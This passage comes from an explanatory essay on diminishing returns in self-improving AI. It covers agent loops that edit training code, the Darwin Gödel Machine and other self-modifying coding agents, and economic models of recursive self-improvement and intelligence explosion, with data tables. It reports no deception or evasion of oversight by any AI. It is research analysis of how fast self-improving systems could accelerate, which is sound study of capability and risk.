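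An extension of Fisher's model shows how this can happen. Suppose each task *i* has its own best version O<sub>*i*</sub>, and the current version *x* sits exactly at the average of all of them. Let the overall score fall as the average squared distance to these best versions rises. A change of length *r* in any direction then gives

new average squared distance = old average squared distance + *r*²

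When a system's average score across tasks is at its peak, every possible change makes that average worse, but each task can still be improved on its own. Fisher's formula still applies to a single task whose best version is at distance 1. In the earlier example of 100 dimensions and steps of length 0.1, about 31% of random changes improve that task.

In their smallest experiment, Gan and Isola trained simple networks to continue curves, then tried 1,000 random perturbations of each, looking for copies that continued a straight line better. A network trained on many kinds of curve had plenty of better copies nearby. A network trained only on straight lines was already almost perfect, and no perturbation improved it. No perturbation improved an untrained network either, because every good version was too far away for the perturbations to reach.

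The language models in the most striking results were like the network trained on many curves. Qwen2.5 3B solved about 80% of GSM8K but only 10% of Countdown, and RandOpt added 7 points on GSM8K and 48 on Countdown. A model can be good in general and still do poorly on a particular puzzle, so the fact that many changes can improve its performance there doesn't contradict Minsky's claim.

"Already good" must therefore mean close to the best achievable on the score used to decide which changes to keep. Being good on average over many tasks is enough only if that average is the score. The rise in solution density on GSM8K is harder to explain this way, because the larger models were better at that task too. But the small models may have received too much noise, just as a long step on Fisher's hill fails where a shorter one would succeed. A direct test would be to train one model on GSM8K until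 its score stopped rising, and measure the solution density before and after, using noise that disturbed its answers equally both times.

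## What AI agents find when they improve code step by step

An AI agent that edits code reads the program, picks a change that might help and tests it, whereas Gan and Isola added untargeted noise to language models. Logs of such agents often include failed edits as well as successful ones, so researchers can track the success rate as the code improves.

### Training code in a keep-or-discard loop

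AutoSOTA, a system from Tsinghua University, uses an agent to improve the code behind a published machine-learning result. The agent changes the code, tests the change with a full training job, then keeps or discards it and repeats the process. In *Rehearse*, Ji and Ding (2026) analysed the system's public logs. They found that 70% of changes helped in the first two iterations of a run, compared with 43% from the sixth iteration on. The average gain from a helpful change fell from 3.6% to 0.3%.

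The average improvement per try, calculated as the success rate times the gain, fell twentyfold, from about 2.5% early in a run to 0.13% later. Part of this drop may come from the order of the tries rather than from increased difficulty, because the agent chose that order and may have started with its best ideas. If some runs lasted longer than others, the later figures also come from a different mix of tasks.

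Noise could also distort the success rates. The analysis counts any rise in the score as a success, however small. When scores vary from one training run to the next, a change that has no real effect will beat the current version nearly half the time. Some of the late successes may therefore be luck, in which case the true success rate fell by more than the measured drop from 70% to 43%.

Code that an expert has already tuned leaves an agent fewer improvements to find. In March 2026, the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy released a minimal loop of this kind called autoresearch. The agent edits one file of training code and is scored on how well the resulting model predicts unseen text. Karpathy ran it on nanochat, his program for training small language models, which he had already tuned by hand. He reported that about 700 tries produced about 20 changes worth keeping, which together made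 training about 11% faster. About 3% of the tries succeeded, and each kept change was worth roughly half a percent on average. These totals don't show whether successes became rarer during the run, but the agent did find improvements that an expert had missed.

A longer log comes from Parameter Golf, an OpenAI challenge to use ten minutes on eight processors to train the best language model that fits in 16 megabytes. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a leading public entry to ten agents, each responsible for one aspect of the code. The agents made 900 tries and found 36 improvements, 16 of them in the first 200 tries. The score improved by 0.73% over those 200 tries and by only 0.09% over the next 700.

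In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) followed a single agent for ten weeks as it designed an unusual kind of image classifier, keeping or discarding each change it tried. Over the first 42 tries, accuracy on a standard set of small images rose from 70% to 95%. The first change, which added a common component the design had lacked, accounted for 21 percentage points of that gain.

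The table splits each project into stages. The progress column spreads the gains from the successful tries over all the tries.

| Project and stage | Success rate | Average gain per success | Average progress per try |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSOTA, iterations 1–2 | 70% | 3.6% | 2.5% |
| AutoSOTA, iteration 6 onwards | 43% | 0.3% | 0.13% |
| Parameter Golf, tries 1–200 | 8% | 0.045% | 0.0036% |
| Parameter Golf, tries 201–900 | 2.9% | 0.004% | 0.0001% |
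| Image classifier, tries 1–6 | 67% | 5.71 points | 3.8 points |
| Image classifier, tries 7–13 | 71% | 0.32 points | 0.23 points |
| Image classifier, tries 14–42 | 21% | 0.17 points | 0.035 points |

In all three projects, the gain per success fell much more than the success rate. In AutoSOTA, the success rate fell by a factor of 1.6 and the gain by a factor of 12. Fisher's model predicts the reverse for steps of a fixed length, where the success rate falls sharply while the gains shrink slowly. But agents can vary the length of their steps. When they run out of big ideas, they can make small adjustments, which succeed more often but gain less. They may also recognise some of the largest gains in advance and take them first.

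Accuracy can't exceed 100%, which explains part of the drop in the image classifier's gains. Each success removed about 30% of the remaining errors in the first six tries, 5% in the next seven and 3% after that. That is a tenfold fall, compared with a 34-fold fall when the gains are measured in percentage points.

Large gains don't always come first, because one change can make another worthwhile. When Ning and colleagues ran their agents on nanochat, the seventh try sped up a slow part of the training code. The twentieth used the saved time to train on more text and produced the largest gain of the run. Only five of the 200 tries succeeded, but the test score rose by 39%.

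### A slow stretch that was not a peak

The image classifier had improved slowly for a long time and seemed to have reached a local peak. Safdar and Saadeldin then gave the agent access to published papers and encouraged it to change the code as well as the settings. The share of its tries that changed the code rose from 5% to 76%. Its success rate rose from 21% to 38%, and each success removed about 4% of the remaining errors. The agent had nearly run out of useful changes to the settings, but changes to the code could still improve the classifier.

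This was a single run, and the researchers changed the agent's tools and instructions at the same time, so nobody can tell which mattered more. Two training techniques that had lowered accuracy on the first set of pictures raised it on a new set with ten times as many categories.

The agent slowed down again on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, where only two of 18 tries succeeded. It wrote in its notes that it needed to "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family". But the five tries after its second success were all variations on the change it had just kept, and all five failed.

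Safdar and Saadeldin blame the keep-or-discard rule for much of this caution. Under that rule, the agent can't return to an earlier design or combine two changes that each do harm alone. They also attribute some of the caution to the agent itself, which kept making safe proposals after a bold one failed, even when its instructions allowed another bold attempt.

### What the agent knows about earlier attempts

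An agent can save training runs by judging its ideas before testing them. Ji and Ding measured how well language models do this, using 366 pairs of changes from the AutoSOTA logs. In 296 pairs, both changes started from the same version of the code and only one had helped. In the other 70, both had helped, and the models had to pick the one with the larger gain. Three models judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. A verdict counted only if the model picked the same change both times.

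When the code contained few successful changes, 82.8% of the models' verdicts were right. Once it contained three or more, only 56.9% were, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The share of pairs on which the models gave a consistent verdict rose from 76% to 85%, so they became less accurate without becoming more hesitant. Ji and Ding call this pattern the "confidence cliff".

Later pairs may be harder to judge for other reasons, such as smaller differences between the changes. But the models judged them much more accurately when Ji and Ding showed them similar earlier attempts and how each had turned out. Accuracy on the later pairs rose to 83.5%, although the models reached a verdict on only 77% of them. This suggests that luck didn't decide most of the late results, since no judge could have predicted results that depended on luck.

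The models were 70.8% accurate on the later pairs when shown the whole record, and 80.9% accurate when shown a written summary. A simple rule that avoided changes resembling past failures was right on only 47.8% of the pairs it decided, though it decided just 23. The rule ignores that a failed change can indicate which direction to try next. In one run, lowering a setting called weight decay had failed, but raising it succeeded three times in a row.

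Ji and Ding built these findings into a loop called Rehearse. The agent proposes five changes, compares them using records of similar attempts, and tests only the most promising. They ran it for 100 experiments on nanochat, with five repetitions. An ordinary loop improved the score by 7.1% on average. Choosing among five proposals without the records raised the improvement to 8.4%, and adding the records raised it to 10.7%. These comparisons don't count the computing time used by the extra judging.

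Rehearse still slowed down. Its first 30 experiments improved the score by 8.9%, and the remaining 70 added only 1.8 points. Part of the fast start was one large gain from reducing the batch size, the number of examples the network learns from at each step.

Ning and colleagues found an even larger effect of shared records in Parameter Golf. Ten agents that couldn't see earlier results found three improvements in 200 tries, while agents that could see them found 16. The agents without records exceeded the evaluation time limit in 61.5% of their tries, compared with 19% for the others, partly because they didn't know how close the current version was to the limit. Both groups started from the same code, so the fivefold difference in success rate came from what the agents knew. A falling success rate for directed changes can therefore mean that the code has become harder to improve or that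 the agent has lost track of earlier results.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Some agents edit their own code. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite will help. In 2025, Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine, which replaces the proof with a test on programming tasks. Its agents consist of a language model and surrounding code, such as tools for reading and changing files. They modify only the surrounding code.

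The system keeps an archive of agents and repeatedly picks a parent from it. He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, gives the rule. An agent's chance of becoming the next parent is proportional to

σ(10(*s* − 0.5))/(1 + *c*)

where *s* is its score, *c* is the number of children it already has, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>). If neither has children, an agent that scores 50% is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that scores 20%. After the better agent has had nine children, the two are about equally likely. The search therefore favours good agents without abandoning the others.

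For most edits, the system picks one of the parent agent's failed tasks at random. A language model reads the failure log and proposes a general improvement, which the parent makes to a copy of its own code. The system tests the new agent on ten tasks, and on more if it does well. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software projects, the best score rose from 20% to 50% in 80 iterations.

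That rise doesn't show that the edits fixed the failures that prompted them. The system picks the failed task at random, so He could compare how often an edit repaired that task with how often it repaired the parent's other failures. Across 145 edits in six runs, 12 repaired their target, and chance would have produced about 16. The edits thus affected their targets much as random changes would. But an improvement that helped every task equally would give the same result, and the proposing model had instructions to look for general improvements. For example, three different failures each led it to propose letting the agent change a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files.

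The system sometimes replaced the failed task with a goal written by people, such as preventing empty answers. Those edits raised the score by 0.34 points on average, about the same as the 0.33 points from edits based on a failed task.

### Seven tasks repaired, six broken

He found that a typical edit in the main SWE-bench run repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. For a parent that passed 40% of them, that means repairing 7 of 35 failing tasks and breaking 6 of 23 passing ones. The probabilities in the earlier break-even formula are then *f* = 0.20 and *b* = 0.26, so

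break-even level = 0.20/(0.20 + 0.26) ≈ 43%

Such a parent is already close to the break-even level, above which the average edit does harm. Some of the 13 changed results are noise, because each agent was evaluated only once. The noise estimate from He corresponds to about four chance reversals, if tasks flip independently. Removing two from each count moves the break-even level only to about 45%.

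The formula fails for weaker agents if *f* and *b* stay the same. It predicts that an edit to an agent scoring 20% will add 0.8 × 0.20 − 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.108, or nearly 11 points. A separate run, in which every working child replaced its parent, tested this. It started at 20%, its average edit added 0.1 points, and its best score in 80 iterations was 23.3%. In simulations of the run, He found that an average gain of more than about half a point per edit would be hard to reconcile with a best score that low.

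One possible explanation is that most failing tasks are too hard for the language model, whatever code surrounds it. Edits would then keep fixing and breaking the same borderline tasks, and their average effect could be close to zero at both 20% and 40%. In the main run, about 17% of failures showed measurable signs of a problem in the surrounding code, such as an empty answer. The other failures may have had less visible causes that an edit could still fix.

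He also tested edits under more controlled conditions. A small language model answered 180 reasoning questions using a page of instructions, then revised the instructions after seeing one of its failures. He used two versions of the instructions, a clean one and one with deliberate errors, such as an order to round arithmetic answers to the nearest ten.

| Starting instructions | Starting accuracy | Failures repaired | Correct answers broken | Break-even level | Average change |
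|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With deliberate errors | 53.3% | 25% | 11% | 69% | +5.4 points |
| Clean | 79.4% | 28% | 31% | 47% | −19.0 points |

Revisions improved the worse instructions and damaged the better ones, as Minsky's paradox predicts. Much of the damage came from rewriting a line about the length and format of answers, which often made the model run out of space or answer in the wrong form. Even if revisions had broken only 11% of correct answers, the clean instructions would have lost about 3 points on average, because there were only 37 failures to repair but 143 correct answers that revisions could break.

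In a second study, He prevented the model from changing the format rules and had it make eight successive revisions, discarding any that scored worse on a separate set of questions. When the starting instructions included the rounding rule, two versions of this loop and an established method called GEPA each gained 13 to 15 points by removing it. When they started from clean instructions, their average scores on new questions changed by between -0.3 and +0.6 points.

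### Progress from edits that average zero

Selection can produce progress even when the average edit leaves the score unchanged. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run, the average edit raised the score by 1.1 points, and the true effects had an estimated standard deviation of about 6.4 points. If the average were zero and the effects followed a normal distribution, half of the edits would help. A hill climber that had exact scores and kept only the edits that helped would then gain an average of 0.4 × 6.4 ≈ 2.6 points per edit, enough to climb from 20% to 50% in about 12 edits.

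The real system has noisy scores, and many of its edits produce agents that don't work at all. He's simulation included both, along with the archive's rules. It also made the effects of edits smaller as scores rose.

| Run | Median best score in simulation | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|
| Agents edit themselves, with an archive | 51% | 50% |
| The starting agent makes every edit, with an archive | 44% | 39% |
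| Agents edit themselves, without an archive | 24% | 23% |

Edits with an average effect of zero could therefore have produced the rise to 50%. But He took the size of the effects from the same runs, so the match shows only that such edits are enough to explain the rise. The close match in the last row is also weaker evidence than it looks, because He estimated the noise by assuming that edits in that run had no real effect, which meant the simulated score could rise only by luck.

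The gap between 50% and 23% doesn't isolate the benefit of the archive either. Without the archive, a working child replaced its parent even if it scored worse, so that run had no selection for higher scores. An ordinary hill climber might have done much better than 23%. Comparing one with the archive run would show how much keeping old versions adds to selection.

The logs contain no evidence that better agents made better edits, since the effect of an edit did not grow with the parent's score. Over the main run, the average effect fell by 2.1 points every ten generations, which is consistent with improvement getting harder and the agents not improving fast enough to compensate.

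### Editing a better agent without breaking it

Better agents did produce working children more often. To separate the editor's skill from the quality of the agent being edited, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent made all the edits. They compared how often the two versions produced a working child on SWE-bench.

| Editor | First half of the run | Second half of the run |
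|---|---|---|
| Each agent edits itself | 43% | 55% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 42% | 23% |

With a fixed editor, the share of edits that ruined the agent rose from 58% to 77% as the agents improved. This result is close to Minsky's claim as he originally worded it. When agents edited themselves, the share of ruined agents fell from 57% to 45%.

A statistical model of results on both SWE-bench and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, shows the same pattern. Under the fixed editor, each 10-point rise in the parent's score cut the odds of a working child by about 60%. Under self-editing, the estimated odds rose slightly. The later agents may have been better at programming, or their code may have suited their own way of editing. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

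An edited agent can work without being better than its parent. If 43% of a system's edits produce working agents at the start, that share can grow by a factor of at most 2.3, because it can't exceed 100%. Once all its edits produce working agents, only better edits can speed up progress.

### Edits based on comparisons

The Darwin Gödel Machine shows its editor one failure at a time, which may not be enough to locate a fault. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the editor two attempts to compare. These are either one agent's attempts at two different tasks, or attempts at the same task by two agents from different branches of the archive. When the task is the same, one of the agents has often succeeded.

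Comparing failures narrows the search for their cause. Suppose two failed tasks each depend on ten parts of the agent's code but share only two of them. If a single fault caused both failures, it must be in one of the two shared parts. An editor that picks one of these at random has a 50% chance of finding the fault, compared with 10% if it had only one failure to examine and picked from all ten parts.

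Liu and colleagues compared their system with the Huxley–Gödel Machine, which chooses parents by how well their descendants perform but still bases each edit on one failure. Both systems used the same language model and ran 200 task evaluations. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the starting agent scored 68.3%. The Huxley–Gödel Machine raised this to 73.3% and the new system raised it to 78.3%. On Polyglot, the starting agent scored 50.8%, which the Huxley–Gödel Machine raised to 77.9% and the new system raised to 93.2%.

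The lead on SWE-bench Verified is three tasks out of 60, which could easily be chance. The lead on Polyglot is much larger, but runs of the same system can differ too. When Liu and colleagues removed the comparisons between agents, their system scored 74.6% on Polyglot, below the Huxley–Gödel Machine, which uses neither kind of comparison. A difference of a few points between single runs therefore probably means little.

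The new system's improvements also carried over to other tests. Without further changes, the agent that had evolved on Polyglot scored 26.7% on tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems. The starting agent scored 16.7%, and the Huxley–Gödel Machine's agent scored 13.3%.

### Combining edits without task scores

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) removes task scores from the search. Its system, ELITE, separately improves seven copies of the same agent. A language model then reads the seven versions, identifies which changes are compatible, and writes a new agent that combines them. Automatic checks confirm only that the new agent runs properly.

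The agents were developed on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and then tested on two other sets of tasks. The table gives their average scores over three runs with the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Test | Starting agent | Darwin Gödel Machine | Huxley–Gödel Machine | ELITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, used by the two Gödel machines to guide the search | 60.0% | 86.7% | 88.3% | 85.6% |
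| SWE-bench Verified | 64.0% | 63.3% | 65.3% | 73.3% |
| Polyglot | 64.0% | 62.7% | 64.7% | 69.3% |

The two Gödel machines gained more than 26 points on the tasks they used for selection and almost nothing on the others. They seem to have overfitted to the selection tasks, like the earlier program that learned a fixed set of answers. ELITE searched without any task evaluations, so it couldn't tune itself to the scores. The Gödel machines needed about 800 evaluations each.

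ELITE's first seven edits were far more successful than the typical edit in He's logs. In the run that Ren and colleagues examined closely, six of the seven raised the score from 60.0% to between 76.7% and 83.3%, and the other lowered it to 3.3%. The starting agent had obvious weaknesses that many different edits could fix, such as failing to show the full output of commands.

Later edits in that run helped much less. The first update added 21.7 points, producing a combined agent that scored 81.7%. Over the next eight generations, ELITE adopted four more updates, two of which lowered the score. Together, these four added 5.0 points, bringing the final agent to 86.7%.

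But the first step doesn't always bring most of the gain. Ren and colleagues also started from mini-swe-agent, an established agent, with Claude Opus 5.5 as its language model. Its score on SWE-bench Pro was 71.7% at the start, 73.3% after the first accepted update, 80.0% after the third and 83.3% after the sixth. One task counts for more than a percentage point on this test, so the exact pattern may be chance. Still, the run shows an agent can keep finding improvements after a small first gain.

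Without the checks on whether an agent runs, the final agents averaged 59.4% on SWE-bench Pro, slightly below the starting agent. Combining edits lowered scores on the tasks used for development. A single run that tested the seven versions and kept the best instead of combining them scored 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro but only 62.0% on Polyglot.

### Changing the search procedure

Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Organon*, let an agent revise how it searches. The agent writes programs to solve a problem. Between batches of tries, it can change how it chooses which programs to build on, what kinds of edits it makes and which old versions it keeps. It can't change the official score or its limit of 100 tries.

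Organon beat three other search systems on all ten programming contest problems in one collection, with an average score 20.5% above that of the next best system, EvoX. It also produced the fastest code on three of four problems that involved speeding up graphics processor calculations. It fell behind on two of three mathematical problems: packing circles into a square and spreading points inside a triangle. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the search may have reached strong arrangements that were hard to improve in the number of tries available.

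Some of the revisions addressed obstacles from earlier examples. On one contest problem, the agent found that edits of 20 to 140 lines had improved the parent program in 24 of 61 tries, while only one of 11 larger edits had. It then favoured the smaller edits, much as Rechenberg's rule shortens steps when too few succeed. On another problem, the agent noticed that large redesigns had helped only when the parent program was short. Its selection rule had been deleting short programs because they scored lower, so the agent began to protect the best of them.

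Organon's ability to edit its own search also caused mistakes. In one run, the agent wrote a survival rule backwards, so it kept the five worst programs. The agent later found the error and restored a program the rule had deleted, which was possible only because the search kept a record of deleted versions. The final winner descended from that program.

The results don't yet show how much the revisions contributed. On 14 of the 21 problems, at least 70% of the improvement came after the first revision. But the first revision usually came after only four of the 100 tries, so most of the improvement would probably have come after that point even without revisions. Ahmed and colleagues leave it to future work to repeat the runs with individual revisions removed.

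## Does rising difficulty stop a system that improves itself?

Suppose each improvement to a system takes twice as much work to find as the one before, but also makes the system three times as fast at finding improvements. If the first takes 12 months, the second takes 8 and the third just over 5, so progress speeds up even though the work keeps getting harder. If each improvement made the system only one and a half times as fast, the first three would take 12, 16 and about 21 months.

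Rising difficulty therefore doesn't settle whether a self-improving system slows down. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, better agents didn't seem to make better edits, but they all relied on the same language model. AI companies now use their models to help develop new ones, so the system searching for improvements can improve much more than in that experiment.

### A model of the race

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. They apply it to *algorithmic efficiency*, *A*, which measures how little computing a developer needs to train a model to a given standard. If new methods halve the computing needed, *A* doubles. Leaving out a constant, the model is

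growth rate of *A* = *E*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>−β</sup>

where *E* is research effort. The number λ sets how much extra effort helps, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The number β sets how quickly research gets harder. With β = 1, each doubling of *A* halves the growth that the same effort produces.

If a fixed number of people do all the research, growth slows whenever β is positive. But if AI does the research, more efficient software lets the same computers run more AI researchers. In the simplest case effort rises in proportion to *A*, so

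growth rate of *A* = *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>

Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. The ratio *r* = λ/β measures returns to research, and the dividing line is *r* = 1. In the table, λ is 1 and *A* starts at a pace that would double it in 12 months.

| | β = 1.5 (*r* = 0.67) | β = 1 (*r* = 1) | β = 0.5 (*r* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling of *A* | 14.3 months | 12 months | 10.1 months |
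| Second | 20.3 | 12 | 7.2 |
| Third | 28.7 | 12 | 5.1 |
| Fourth | 40.6 | 12 | 3.6 |
| Fifth | 57.4 | 12 | 2.5 |
| All five | 161 | 60 | 28 |

Research gets harder in every column. With β = 0.5, each doubling of *A* cuts the growth from a given amount of effort by 29%, but effort also doubles, so growth is 41% faster. Each doubling therefore takes less time than the last, and *A* becomes infinite after about 35 months. No real system can become infinite, so the model must stop being accurate before then, though possibly after a very large speed-up.

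With β = 1.5, progress slows but never stops. *A* follows the curve (1 + 0.35*t*)<sup>2</sup>, where *t* is time in years. This is the same type of curve as the power law for Lenski's bacteria, with a larger exponent.

### Is the ratio above 1 for AI software?

If *A* has grown at a steady rate while effort also grew, then *E*<sup>λ</sup> and *A*<sup>β</sup> must have risen in proportion. Then *r* equals the logarithmic growth rate of *A* divided by that of *E*.

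Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates of both rates. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. By one estimate, researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing models. If staff numbers grow 2.5-fold a year and the other two-thirds is computing that grows as fast as the stock of chips, research effort roughly triples each year. The table shows what that would imply for *r*.

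| Estimated yearly gain in efficiency | Implied *r* |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small training runs) | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, the largest runs) | 0.8 |
| 3-fold (pretraining) | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of training) | 1.1 |
| 10-fold (all stages of training) | 2.1 |

Estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, rely on a 2025 analysis by Ho and Whitfill, which put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three branches of AI research. They calculate that full automation would make progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half if *r* stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed progress.

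One objection is that growth in computing inflates these estimates. Some new methods help large training runs much more than small ones, so they look better as companies buy more chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, works through an invented case in which a company triples its computing between two models. The new methods are 3.3 times as efficient as the old ones at the new scale, but only 2.5 times as efficient at the old scale. The smaller figure is the right one for predicting what happens when software improves but the number of chips hardly changes.

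Davidson expects the correction to be small in practice, because companies probably measure efficiency every few months, before their computing has grown much. But in the invented case it lowers *r* by about a quarter. A correction of that size would take Ho and Whitfill's lowest estimate from 1.2 to 0.9 and their highest from 1.9 to 1.4, so it could determine whether *r* is above 1 if the true value is near the low end.

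Computing power could also limit progress more directly, since researchers need it to test their ideas. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce runaway progress if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. The limit is much weaker if small experiments reliably predict what works at full scale, but nobody knows which is the case. Large training runs can also take three months or more, no matter how capable the researchers are.

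Work that AI can't speed up may also slow self-improvement. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training as a whole 1.8 times as efficient. Making it a hundred times as efficient raises the overall gain only to 1.98, and no improvement to that process alone can bring the gain to 2. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up while AI improves the easier parts and slows down when the remaining parts make up most of the work.

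Cunningham and colleagues also tested the assumption that effort rises in proportion to efficiency. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale. For progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports from engineers suggest the gain is about 9%. At that rate, ten points would make research 2.4 times as productive, but the model requires 4 times. The estimate is rough, and they note that the 9% figure has been rising.

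### The bootstrap fallacy

Whether a self-improving machine eventually reaches a limit is a separate question from how fast it improves, and people argued about it long before they had growth rates to measure. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) describes a belief then common among AI researchers that no machine could keep improving itself forever. They called the opposite view the *bootstrap fallacy*, because for fifty years every program that was supposed to improve itself had stopped improving at a disappointing level.

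The best-known examples were two programs by the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat. AM looked for interesting mathematical concepts, and its successor, Eurisko, could also revise its own rules of thumb. Hall thinks these programs came closest to the kind of learning people wanted, but both stopped making much progress after a promising start.

In Hall's explanation, such a program searches, builds something from what it finds, and then has a larger space to search. For example, a program that makes new concepts by combining two old ones has 190 pairs to try when it knows 20 concepts and 19,900 when it knows 200. Unless the number of useful pairs grows as fast, its success rate falls.

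Hall replies that evolution faces the same problem and, by the same reasoning, should have stopped at single-celled life. Since it didn't, something must keep narrowing the search as organisms become more complex. Hall doesn't identify it, but duplicated genes and separate organs could be part of the answer because they make some changes less dangerous.

Hall finds the example of science more convincing. Individual scientists have limited memories and die, but the scientific community has no obvious limit to what it can learn. When one way of thinking stops producing results, scientists replace it with another, even one that conflicts with intuition, as the idea of a planet spinning through space once did. Copies of a machine as intelligent as a person could form their own scientific community, so Hall concludes that unlimited self-improvement is possible.

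These replies are good evidence against a low ceiling, but they don't show that progress would be fast. Multicellular life took billions of years to appear. Science has kept advancing partly because the number of researchers has grown, in the United States by about a hundredfold in seven decades. Studies of computer hardware, farming and drug development found that each field needed far more researchers to maintain the same rate of progress. In the growth model, a constant rate of progress with rapidly growing effort doesn't show that *r* is above 1.

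Hall also objects that the growth model treats effort as a single quantity. Chimpanzees would never build even a chimpanzee-level AI, however long they worked at it. If some discoveries need a better mind and not just more thinking time, a million copies of a mediocre AI researcher may not make them.

### A ceiling or a growing set of changes

Both of Hall's examples kept improving by finding new kinds of change. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, make a similar idea precise in what they call the *stationarity dichotomy*. An AI agent revises its work in rounds, and round *t* raises the quality by η<sub>*t*</sub> on average. If the quality starts at *V*<sub>0</sub> and can't exceed a ceiling *B*, then

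η<sub>1</sub> + η<sub>2</sub> + η<sub>3</sub> + … ≤ *B* − *V*<sub>0</sub>

If quality has a ceiling, the gains can't add up to more than the distance to it, so they must shrink towards zero. If every gain is at least some fixed amount, quality eventually passes any ceiling. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that an agent's returns diminish as long as the set of changes it can reach stays fixed, and that it can avoid diminishing returns only if this set keeps growing.

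The arithmetic is correct, but it isn't enough to establish the conclusion. The proof assumes a maximum quality, not a fixed set of edits. A small, fixed set of edits, such as adding a single character, can produce any program if applied enough times. And if quality runs from 0 to 1, as in the main theorem, gains must shrink even if the agent keeps discovering new kinds of edit. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed maximum is the most difficult assumption, because an open-ended goal might not have one.

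There is also a case between these two, in which gains shrink towards zero but their total still passes any ceiling. The earlier series ½, ⅓, ¼ and the power law for Lenski's bacteria are both examples, so diminishing gains don't by themselves show that a limit exists.

A ceiling also doesn't prevent a long acceleration. An agent that starts at 30 on a scale of 100 could gain 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 32 points over six rounds, reaching 93 before its gains have to shrink.

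Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues apply the argument to agents whose language model stays the same while they rewrite the surrounding code, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine. They assume that new code can open up new changes. For example, an agent might write a script that runs tests separately, then use it to check repairs it couldn't check before. They also assume that each model limits how good the agent can get, whatever code surrounds it. On those assumptions, such an agent could improve quickly for a while but would eventually level off unless someone retrained the model.

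The researchers propose testing this by keeping a model fixed and adding tools one at a time, but they haven't run the experiment. Their existing evidence doesn't identify the cause of a slowdown. When agents repeatedly revised their solutions to 55 programming tasks, each extra round helped less, but the tasks still unsolved were also harder. In 401 real development sessions, the amount of changed code fell from one saved version to the next, and it fell in the same way in 9,395 sessions from before programmers had AI tools.

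Adding agents may not help much either. Choosing the best answer from several agents can't beat the best answer any of them can reach, though it may find that answer sooner. A majority vote can do better, but only if the agents make different mistakes. Thirty agents built on models from one family tended to fail on the same tasks, and on 23 of the 55 tasks, most of them failed.

### The acceleration in 2026

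AI companies keep changing their models, so their records are a better test of whether difficulty is rising faster than the ability to overcome it. These records include *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures and proposed loss as a shared measure of progress.

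overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a later model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics had about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

METR, which evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to data on pretraining loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

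*Scaling laws*, the formulas that relate a model's loss to the computing and data used to train it, would normally predict a slowdown. For illustration, suppose loss equals 0.5 + 0.5*C*<sup>−0.1</sup>, where *C* is the amount of computing compared with the first model. Each tenfold increase in *C* then removes about a fifth of the loss above 0.5:

| Computing | Loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|
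| 1 | 1.00 | |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.06 |

If computing grows tenfold every year, loss falls by less each year. More efficient methods have the same effect as more computing, so loss depends on *effective compute*, the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. For loss to fall seven times as fast on a curve like this, the logarithm of effective compute has to grow more than seven times as fast.

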